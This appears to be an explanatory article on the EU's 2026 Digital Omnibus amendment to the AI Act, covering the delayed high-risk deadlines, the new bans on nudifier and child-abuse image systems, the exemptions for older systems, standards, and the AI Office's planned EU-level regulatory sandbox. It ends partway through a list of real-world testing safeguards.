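# The EU Digital Omnibus on AI and its EU-level regulatory sandbox

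## The AI Act and how it came to be amended

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is the first amendment to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its largest effect is to delay the AI Act's strictest rules, those for "high-risk" AI systems, which now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, sixteen and twelve months later than planned. It also lets the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, open a regulatory sandbox at EU level. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which a company develops and tests an innovative AI system for a limited time before marketing it. The Omnibus also allows companies to test more kinds of AI system in real-world conditions, outside the laboratory and before any sale.

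The Commission calls a package that changes existing laws to simplify them an "omnibus". It has proposed ten since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The seventh included the AI amendment.

### How the AI Act works

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline* it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules get stricter as the possible harm grows. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal, but the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must meet detailed requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness, and show in a conformity assessment that it has done so. Deployers, who use the system in their work, also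 have duties. The Act sets transparency duties as well. For example, a provider whose system generates images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial. Most other AI systems carry hardly any obligations.

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter. A large language model is one such model, and a chatbot or recruitment tool built on it is an AI system. The model's provider has duties regardless of what anyone builds on it. The system's risk class depends on its own use.

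The AI Act can classify a system as high-risk because of how it is used or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the sensitive areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. A program that a bank uses to score loan applicants falls under this annex. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. A system is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product has to pass an assessment by an outside body. An example is an AI component that cuts off an insulin pump before it delivers a dangerous dose.

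Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law, to products covered by Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Very little of the Act applies to products covered by Section B, such as aircraft, and AI requirements for them have to come through the sector's own legislation. Disagreement over which section a law belongs in nearly caused the Omnibus to fail.

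National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission alone, through the AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. Systems built on those models don't fit neatly into either category, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the Omnibus itself, changed who supervises them. The AI Office now has exclusive competence where the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. It also has exclusive competence over systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, a category from the EU's Digital Services Act. The AI Office therefore supervises a model developer's own chatbot, while a national authority normally supervises a recruitment tool that a start-up builds on another company's model.

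The same-group rule has exceptions. National authorities still supervise systems related to Annex I products, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide. They also supervise deployers, such as a firm outside the group that only uses the chatbot. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions.

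The legislators staggered the start of all this:

- 2 February 2025: the prohibitions
- 2 August 2025: the duties for general-purpose models
- 2 August 2026: most of the rest, including the rules for Annex III systems
- 2 August 2027: the rules for Annex I systems

The first two dates passed as planned. By the autumn of 2025 the third was at risk, because the harmonised standards were late and many member states had not yet appointed their authorities. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

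### Two proposals on one day

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with latest possible start dates in December 2027 and August 2028. It also eased several duties, expanded the AI Office's supervisory role and widened the options for testing, including an EU-level sandbox.

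The Commission published a separate proposal on the same day to change data protection and other digital law. It covers the General Data Protection Regulation, the ePrivacy Directive, the cybersecurity directive NIS2 and the Data Act (Conventus Law, 2026). Press reports have often treated the two proposals as one, but the data proposal has its own procedure and is still a proposal in December 2026. The member states agreed their position on it on 21 October (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), almost three months after the AI amendment became law.

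### What the Council and Parliament wanted

The Council, where the governments of the member states sit, and the directly elected European Parliament must both approve a law of this kind. Each first settles its own amendments. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed talks called trilogues.

The Council moved first, under Cyprus's presidency. Its main change was to fix the dates on which the delayed high-risk rules would start. Under the Commission's draft, the rules would have started six months (Annex III) or twelve months (Annex I) after the Commission decided that enough support was in place, with two latest dates as a backstop, so a company could not have known its deadline until the Commission decided. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), of 12 February, dropped that mechanism and made the backstop dates the fixed start dates.

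The same text reversed some of the Commission's proposed deregulation. A provider may conclude that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk, for example because it does only a narrow preparatory task. The Commission wanted to drop the requirement to register such systems in the EU's database. The member states kept the requirement but shortened the form. They also insisted that companies may process sensitive personal data to look for bias only where strictly necessary.

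The Council was cautious about products. The Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), of 5 March, adds a recital on the relationship between the AI Act and product law. It lists risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack, and describes the AI Act as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them". The Council proposed that the Commission issue guidance on fitting the AI checks into those that manufacturers already carry out. It agreed its negotiating mandate on 13 March. In the Council of the EU's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, the presidency cited legal certainty and the EU's "digital sovereignty" as its reasons for moving quickly.

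Two parliamentary committees shared the file, and EPRS (2026), Parliament's research service, names their rapporteurs as Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. The full Parliament voted on 26 March, with 569 in favour, 45 against and 23 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, members chose the same two fixed dates as the Council, which left almost nothing to negotiate on the delay itself. They gave providers already on the market until 2 November 2026 to start marking AI-generated content, less than the six months from August that the Commission and the Council's drafts had allowed. They also made two larger changes, adding a ban on "nudifier" systems and allowing lighter obligations under the AI Act for products that sector laws already regulate.

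### The April breakdown

Talks that began on 28 April broke down over that last point after about twelve hours. *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (Bracy, 2026) cites a report that they ended around two in the morning over Parliament's push to move product laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Under that change, makers of products such as medical devices and toys would have dealt with AI only through their own sector's law.

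Germany strongly backed the push. Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted looser rules for industrial AI, arguing that sector law already covers many of the products, and a Siemens spokesperson called for an end to "double regulation". Kokalari agreed and told the Council to show it was serious about cutting overlap. But some of the sharpest objections came from inside Parliament. Brando Benifei, an Italian member whom Bracy describes as its lead negotiator on AI, warned of "twelve separate compliance logics", one for each law in Section A. McNamara conceded that overlapping rules can be hard to manage, but The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) quotes him as saying that a shift into sector law could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying".

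The effect of moving a product law to Section B depends on what that law already requires. If it makes manufacturers test for biased data or erratic model behaviour, applying the AI Act as well duplicates the work. If it does not, the move leaves a gap until the sector's law requires those tests. The answer can differ between toys and medical scanners, which is an argument against moving all twelve laws at once, and equally against assuming that no overlap exists.

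The nudifier ban was a smaller obstacle. The Next Web reported that both sides already supported it, while Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) named its details as a second point of contention. Both reports can be right, since the two sides could support a ban and still disagree on its wording.

### Why 2 August mattered

All the negotiators wanted the delay, but the old timetable remained law until the Omnibus was in force. Under that timetable, the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply on 2 August 2026, although the standards were still missing and many companies had planned for the later date. To prevent this, the negotiators needed a deal, a vote in Parliament, the Council's approval and publication in the EU's Official Journal, all within about three months. An unrelated dispute over lifts and toys was holding up relief for recruitment software and credit scoring. Kim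 van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, said after the failed session that companies which had done their homework "now face regulatory chaos".

The second attempt produced a provisional agreement, which the Council's timeline dates to 7 May, although the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) dates it to 6 May. The member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May. For marking AI-generated content, the two sides agreed on 2 December 2026, a date between their positions. Of the product laws, they moved only the one on machinery out of Section A.

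For the eleven laws that stayed, the Commission must adopt delegated acts (secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can still block) by 2 August 2027. These acts will remove particular AI Act requirements, case by case, where a product law already gives equal or better protection. Guidelines on combining the two sets of checks are due by 1 August 2027.

Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Opposition had hardly grown since March, but abstentions had risen more than sevenfold. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

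By default, an EU regulation enters into force on the twentieth day after publication, which for the Omnibus would have been 13 August, after the deadline. The legislators had instead provided for the third day, so it took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

### Machinery moves to its own law

Machinery here means everything the Machinery Regulation covers, from industrial robots to forklift trucks. The legislators justified the move by citing "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector" and a possible overlap between the two laws. They did not explain how machines differ from lifts or toys, so the choice seems more like a concession made to reach a deal than the result of an analysis.

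The AI Act still determines whether an AI component in a machine is high-risk, but its requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to the manufacturer. Instead, the Commission has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. If AI standards specific to machinery are not ready by then, a manufacturer may follow the standards written for the AI Act and receive the same presumption of conformity.

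In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) call this a two-year limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind a stack of boxes and leaves no record that would explain why. They add that standards cannot create protection that the legislation does not guarantee.

The complaint is weaker on timing than it sounds, because the rules for the other Annex I products do not start before August 2028 either. But the requirements for a forklift are less certain than those for a medical device. The medical device requirements are already law and will apply when the date arrives, while the forklift requirements depend on an act that the Commission has yet to adopt and that Parliament or the Council could veto. If that act comes late, the AI Act's own requirements do not apply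 in its place.

### The new prohibitions

The proposal contained no new bans, but the Omnibus adds two to Article 5, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. The Next Web traces them to the controversy in late 2025 over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which could be used to digitally undress people in photographs.

One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It allows lawful exceptions, such as police investigations and tests of whether a system's safeguards work.

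Almost any capable image generator could produce such material, so a ban on the capability would have covered them all. The legislators instead prohibited the sale of a system in only two situations. The first is when the system is intended to produce the material. The second is when the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that a user can get without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The European Parliament and Council of the EU suggest measures such as filters on prompts and outputs, training the model to refuse, and channels for reporting abuse. To be adequate, the measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Because the state of the art changes, a filter that is adequate today may not be in two years.

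Deployers break the ban only if they use an AI system for the purpose of producing forbidden images, so it is legal to use a poorly protected image generator for ordinary work or to produce a forbidden image by accident. Someone who uses AI at home to undress a neighbour in a photograph is not a deployer, because the AI Act's definition excludes private use, but this conduct remains a matter for criminal law. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, medical images, or clothing try-on tools that expose nothing or have the person's consent. It also does not cover retouching an existing intimate picture, as long as the change does not expose more or alter the sexual activity shown.

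## Working out when the high-risk rules apply

The high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, whereas the new bans began on the same day for every AI system. Some systems will come under the high-risk rules later, or never, because the AI Act exempts many systems that were on the market before the relevant start date, as long as their design stays the same.

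### From a conditional date to a fixed one

The Omnibus dropped the conditional start in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have applied six months (Annex III) or twelve months (Annex I) after the Commission decided that companies had enough support, and no later than the two dates now in the law. Support could mean harmonised standards, guidelines or "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself.

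If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 March 2027, the rules would have started on 1 September 2027 for a recruitment tool (Annex III) and on 1 March 2028 for a medical device (Annex I). A decision on 1 October 2027 would have led to start dates of 1 April and 1 October 2028. Both are later than the final dates, so the final dates would have applied instead. The decision would have brought the rules into force earlier than the final dates only if the Commission had adopted it before 2 June 2027 for Annex III and before 2 August 2027 for Annex I.

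The mechanism could therefore only have made the rules apply earlier than the final dates. By removing it, Parliament and the Council gave companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed, and a date to plan for. In a recital to the Omnibus, they cite legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays, and tell the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time". But the rules now start on the fixed dates even if those measures are late.

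| Rules | Original date | Proposed date | Enacted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
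| Marking AI-generated content, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, newer systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

### The procedure

Five questions, taken in this order, give the date for a particular system.

1. Is it high-risk? If not, none of the high-risk dates matter.
2. Which annex makes it high-risk? Annex III means 2 December 2027, and Annex I means 2 August 2028.
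3. Was it on the EU market, or in use there, before that date? If not, the provider must comply from the first sale or first use.
4. If it was, has its design changed significantly since that date? If so, the provider must comply in full. If not, the system is exempt.
5. Is it intended for public authorities? If so, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

Two kinds of system need extra care at the second question. The first is systems that fall under both annexes, such as medical software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Their providers follow the assessment procedure in the product law, but the Omnibus sets no separate start date for them, so the cautious choice is to prepare for December 2027. The second is products in Section B of Annex I, which now include machinery. For these, the sector's own law sets the date.

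### What counts as a safety component

Whether the high-risk rules apply often depends on whether an AI system is a "safety component". The original definition covered a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but it did not define "safety function". The legislators thought this could make too many systems high-risk. Under the Omnibus, a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property. AI that serves only user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component, provided its task is unrelated to safety.

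This exclusion doesn't apply if a failure of the system would endanger health and safety. Such a system is a safety component whatever its purpose. For example, an AI system that predicts where a lift's next passenger will be waiting and parks the lift there is a convenience, because a wrong prediction only delays passengers by a few seconds. An AI system that closes the lift doors faster also saves time, but it is a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone. The exclusions therefore narrow the definition less than they appear to. A provider has to work out what happens when its product fails, and can't just describe it as a convenience feature.

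The Omnibus also narrows the condition that the product must need an assessment by an outside body. An assessment no longer counts if it is required only because of a risk unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with other radio equipment.

### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts older systems from the high-risk rules. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moves it to the date those rules start to apply. Because of the delay, a recruitment tool launched in autumn 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Under the old timetable, it would have had to comply at launch. The Act's prohibitions apply to old and new systems alike.

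Providers usually sell many copies of a system, some before the cut-off and some after. According to the recital on this point, a provider that lawfully placed at least one unit on the EU market before the cut-off may keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations or certification, as long as the design doesn't change.

This works well for insulin pumps but less well for online software. The recital does not define a "unit" or a "model" when a provider updates its service every week. Recitals only guide interpretation, and the article itself doesn't mention units.

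The Omnibus also does not define a significant change. A recital in the original AI Act treats it as essentially the same as a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. But an exempt system has never had a conformity assessment under the AI Act, so there is no initial assessment to compare the change with. In November 2025, the European Commission said it was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, which providers of older software will need.

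### Three cases

Suppose a start-up sells the first copy of its CV-screening tool on 15 November 2027. Recruitment is an Annex III area, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The high-risk rules for Annex III areas start to apply on 2 December 2027, seventeen days after the first sale, so the tool is exempt. Identical copies sold in February 2028 are exempt too.

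In June 2028 the start-up redesigns the tool to rank applicants by predicted performance instead of checking their qualifications. That is very likely a significant change, so the new version must meet all the high-risk requirements, including the conformity assessment, with no further grace period. If the start-up had finished the redesign and sold the new version by 1 December 2027, the exemption would have covered that version too.

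**AI in a medical device.** A manufacturer builds an AI component into an insulin pump to stop dangerous doses. The component is meant to prevent harm, the pump needs an outside assessment, and medical-device law is listed in Section A of Annex I, so the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 August 2028. If the first pump of this model reaches the EU market in May 2028, the model is exempt from those rules until its design changes significantly, although medical-device law applies throughout. If the first pump arrives in September 2028, the model must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from launch.

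The same date applies to diagnostic software that is itself a medical device and needs an outside assessment. Such software is high-risk as a product, so its provider doesn't need to determine whether it is a safety component. Bodies that already certify medical devices may also check the AI requirements if their existing approval shows that they meet certain conditions, including on competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules start.

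Suppose a city starts using an AI system in March 2026 to decide who is entitled to housing benefit. Access to essential public services is an Annex III area, so the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027. Because the system was already in use by then, it is exempt at first. But it is intended for a public authority, so both its provider and the city must comply by 2 August 2030, even if it hasn't changed. If the system were significantly redesigned in 2029, they would have to comply that year.

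If the city had waited until January 2028, it would normally have had to comply from the first day. But if another city had been using the same model since 2026, the first-unit rule would give the later city until August 2030 as well. The 2030 deadline also seems to cover some commercial products, such as a CV-screening tool that its provider markets to both ministries and companies.

### What the Omnibus did not postpone

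The delay covers the first three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules, the requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. The dates for most other rules did not change.

The most important of these are the duties for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission has been able to enforce, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. The duties began in August 2025, and providers of models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that builds a recruitment tool on its own new model therefore already has duties for the model, although the high-risk rules will not apply to the tool for another year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. On 16 November, the AI Office described its enforcement work to the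 Advisory Forum, a body that represents companies and civil society.

The transparency duties started on 2 August 2026 as planned. For example, providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. The only transitional period, for marking content from systems already on the market, has just ended.

### Standards, guidelines and authorities in late 2026

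The legislators justified the delay by citing the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities. The Commission requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025.

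That October the two bodies chose a faster procedure. A draft European standard normally goes through an "enquiry", in which national members comment on it, and then a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they now skip the vote if the enquiry is positive, and deal with the comments in the next version. A standard may therefore be published with weaknesses that members have already pointed out.

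The first standard written for the AI Act's high-risk rules, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises, controls and documents its development work. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal. Providers that follow the standard could benefit from the presumption of conformity only from that date.

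CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says "This standard changes everything". EN 18286 supports compliance with Article 17, which concerns the provider's organisation. In October, no harmonised standard covered the requirements for the AI system itself, such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards from the responsible committee and 35 in development, but the 18 include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity went out for enquiry in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard is due to be published on 12 January 2027, and the Commission must then check it against the AI Act. EN 18286 took legal effect about three months after its adoption. At the same pace, the cybersecurity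 standard would take legal effect in April 2027, less than eight months before the Annex III rules start.

Some product laws in Section A let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. Until those exist, it needs an outside body to assess the product.

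On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Commission's guidelines on how to tell whether a system is high-risk are also late. They were due by 2 February 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone that deadline. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, it later extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

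The draft deals only with classification. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that guidance on the obligations themselves is still to come. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish one part of that guidance, on monitoring systems after sale, which is only three months before providers of Annex III systems need it.

Progress on national authorities is harder to measure. The AI Act's chapter on governance has applied since August 2025, yet a year later the legislators were still citing the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as a reason for the delay, without saying how many countries were late. Some cooperation is under way. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, reports that the European AI Board, where the member states coordinate, had enforcement priorities and joint market surveillance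 on its 17 September agenda. This is weak evidence of readiness, because an agenda doesn't show how many countries have an authority with the staff to inspect a recruitment tool or a benefits system.

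## Testing an AI system: the EU-level sandbox and the other routes

A provider that must follow the high-risk rules from December 2027 can find out earlier whether its system would comply by developing and testing it in a regulatory sandbox, under an authority's supervision. The original AI Act already required every member state to have a sandbox. The Omnibus adds Article 57(3a), which allows but does not require the AI Office to establish another at EU level for the systems it supervises.

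### An option without a date

The law provides that the AI Office "may" open this sandbox, so it does not have to, and the law sets no date. The European Commission gave the year 2028 in the explanatory memorandum to its proposal and again in the financial statement, where it expected the sandbox to be fully operational that year. Parliament and the Council did not write the year into the law. In early December 2026, there was no sign that the AI Office had opened the sandbox, set a launch date or invited applications.

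On 4 December the member states agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are a recommendation about sandboxes in any field and do not set up anything at the AI Office. The Commission had proposed them in September. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees that proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

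The Commission planned a small staff for the EU-level sandbox. It estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time posts for its wider supervisory role and the sandbox, 38 of them new and 15 filled by moving existing staff. Only three of the 15 were meant to set up and run the sandbox, and they could support only a few projects at once. One reason for waiting until 2028 was to give the AI Office time to find these three people.

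Under the enacted law, the AI Office is to have "adequate resources" for enforcement, subject to the EU's budget procedure, but the law gives no staff numbers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, days before the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models. The sandbox will probably compete with model evaluation for the same experts.

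### Who can enter

The EU-level sandbox is only for the systems listed in Article 75(1), which the AI Office alone supervises. A system built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group can enter, unless its supervision is left to national authorities under an exception, such as those for Annex I products and critical infrastructure.

For a system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, it doesn't matter who developed the model, and the exceptions don't apply. The proposal contained only the exception for products and required the model and the system to come from the same provider. Parliament and the Council added the other exceptions and extended the rule to companies in the same group.

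A start-up that builds a recruitment tool can therefore enter the EU-level sandbox if it developed the underlying model itself, but not if it uses another firm's model. A large platform can bring in a chatbot built into its service, even if the chatbot runs on a model bought from another firm. A medical device manufacturer cannot enter, even with its own model, because of the exception for products.

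### Priority for companies that mostly cannot enter

SMEs, including start-ups, and SMCs have priority access. The Commission had proposed this for SMEs only. But few companies may benefit from the priority, because few small companies develop a general-purpose model, and an online platform counts as "very large" only if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A small subsidiary of a large technology group doesn't qualify for priority, because the SME definition counts the staff of linked companies.

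Priority access could benefit two kinds of small company: young model developers that also sell their own applications, and suppliers whose AI features a large platform has integrated into its service, since Article 75(1) covers them too. Priority could matter a great deal to these companies if only three people run the sandbox. It does not help the many start-ups that build on other firms' models.

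The narrow scope makes sense because an authority's advice is most useful when the same authority will later enforce the rules. If the AI Office advised a start-up that a German authority supervises, the German authority could later disagree with the advice. In a recital, the European Parliament and Council also mention wanting to avoid overlap with national sandboxes. But the scope makes the EU-level sandbox mainly a service for model developers and platforms, even if the priority rule suggests otherwise.

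A company that the AI Office supervises might have no sandbox to use until the EU-level one opens. The Omnibus preserves the member states' right to run sandboxes for systems "under their supervision", and a national authority could read this phrase as a reason to turn the company away.

### The missing implementing act

The AI Act only outlines the sandbox procedure, so the Commission has to set the details in an implementing act. It must use the examination procedure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 58*), in which a committee of member-state representatives votes on the text. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/*, 2025). Its call for feedback, *Regulatory Sandboxes*, was open to anyone until 13 January 2026. The European Data Protection Supervisor sent formal comments in March (EDPS, 2026).

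In late May the Commission was still working out the details, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version. The draft went out of date when the Omnibus became law, because it still gives August 2026 as the deadline for national sandboxes and does not list the AI Office's sandbox among those to which it fully applies. The Omnibus also requires the implementing act to cover governance, including the role of data protection authorities.

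### A stay in the sandbox

Suppose a company has developed its own language model and wants to sell a tool that uses it to rank job applicants. The details below about the company's time in a sandbox come from the draft, so they may change, and the Commission may set different ones for the EU-level sandbox.

The company first applies. Its tool must not be on the market yet, unless the company is about to modify it substantially. The authority considers why the company needs the sandbox, how innovative the system is, what regulators could learn from the project, and how mature, economically viable and beneficial to the public the project is. The authority has to answer within three months, and the company can appeal. SMEs take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs, while larger companies may have to pay a fee. The draft doesn't mention SMCs, so a company with 500 employees could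 have priority at EU level and still have to pay a fee.

The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. It sets the objectives, an end date, the legal requirements they will examine, the safeguards and, where needed, a procedure for serious incidents. It also records whether the project involves personal data. If the company wants to test the tool on real applicants, the plan for that test becomes part of the sandbox plan, so the company doesn't need a separate procedure. The company should mark confidential information at this stage, because the authority may treat unmarked information as open to disclosure.

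During testing, the authority gives guidance and looks for risks, such as the tool ranking women lower than equally qualified men. The company must reduce any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If it can't, the authority may suspend the test or end the company's participation. The two sides can also agree to extend the project, but they must do so at least 30 days before its planned end.

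Afterwards, the company can ask for written proof of the activities it successfully completed. Within two months, it also receives an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The authority may publish the full report only if the company agrees.

### What participation is worth

A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined for infringing the AI Act. The amended article, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* reproduces, extends this protection to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them actively supervised the project and gave guidance on compliance. The company remains liable for damage, so an applicant whom the ranking tool unlawfully rejects during a test can still sue.

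Some companies may gain little from the protection from fines. Most of the AI Act does not apply to developing and testing a system before it is sold, except for tests in real-world conditions, so a company that tests only in its own laboratory already faces little risk of fines for that work. The sentence on fines also mentions only "prospective providers", so a company that enters the sandbox to redesign a system it already sells can't be sure that it is protected.

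The exit report is evidence of compliance, and authorities and outside assessors must take it "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessments to a reasonable extent. But under the draft, the report creates no presumption of conformity, and leaving the sandbox does not amount to approval to sell. Faster assessment would also make little difference for the ranking tool, which the company would assess itself, because biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that currently involve an outside assessor. The report would help the company more in a later inspection. Outside assessment is common for medical devices, but the EU-level sandbox excludes them.

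A company that enters the sandbox also risks showing its weak points to the AI Office, which keeps its supervisory powers and can later investigate the company. But the company learns early how the office interprets the law, which may be more useful than the exit report. The Commission planned to count requests for access as a measure of the sandbox's success, which would at least show whether providers find it attractive.

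### Personal data in the EU-level sandbox

Testing a recruitment tool may require the CVs of real people, and the AI Office does not enforce data protection law. The proposal would have required the Office to cooperate closely with "relevant competent authorities", but the Commission did not mention data protection authorities in the new paragraph. National authorities already had to involve data protection authorities in sandboxes that use personal data, but the proposal did not clearly extend this duty to the AI Office.

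The European Data Protection Board, where the national data protection authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. The law that Parliament and the Council later adopted is clearer about the role of data protection authorities. Where relevant, the sandbox rules for national authorities now also apply to the AI Office, including the duty to involve data protection authorities and let them supervise the aspects within their powers. The implementing act must also set out how data protection authorities take part.

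If a data protection authority actively supervises a project and gives guidance, a company that follows that guidance is also protected from fines under data protection law. But the law does not settle how the AI Office should work with authorities from several countries on one project.

### National sandboxes

Most start-ups will have to use a national sandbox or test outside any sandbox. The table shows which routes are open to some typical systems.

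| System | EU-level sandbox | National sandbox | Real-world testing outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool on another firm's model | No | Yes | Article 60 |
| Recruitment tool on the developer's own model | Yes, once it opens | Uncertain | Article 60 |
| Chatbot built into a very large platform | Yes, once it opens | Uncertain | Article 60 only if high-risk |
| Medical device with high-risk AI | No | Yes | Article 60 |
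| Car with high-risk AI | No | Only once car law includes the AI requirements | Article 60a, if the country allows it |

Each member state must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original AI Act required. The Commission had not proposed this extension. Member states may run a sandbox jointly or join an existing one that gives their companies equivalent coverage.

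Under the old timetable, the sandboxes were due on the day the Annex III rules started, too late to help anyone prepare. Now they are due four months before the rules start, which is still tight. If an authority opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes three months to choose among the first applicants, those chosen will begin agreeing on their plans in November 2027, a month before the rules start.

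The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some authorities may receive more resources than others, and that providers might choose the less strict sandboxes. Common rules would limit this, which makes the delay to the implementing act more serious. The Omnibus also does less for coordination than the Commission wanted, because national authorities "may" support joint sandboxes, whereas the proposal would have required them to.

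### Real-world testing under Article 60

A provider can also test a high-risk system on real people without entering a sandbox. Article 60 of the AI Act originally allowed this only for Annex III systems. The Omnibus extends this option to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Other laws on testing still apply, so a manufacturer of insulin pumps must also follow the rules on clinical investigations.

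The main safeguards in Article 60 are:

- The provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority for approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision.
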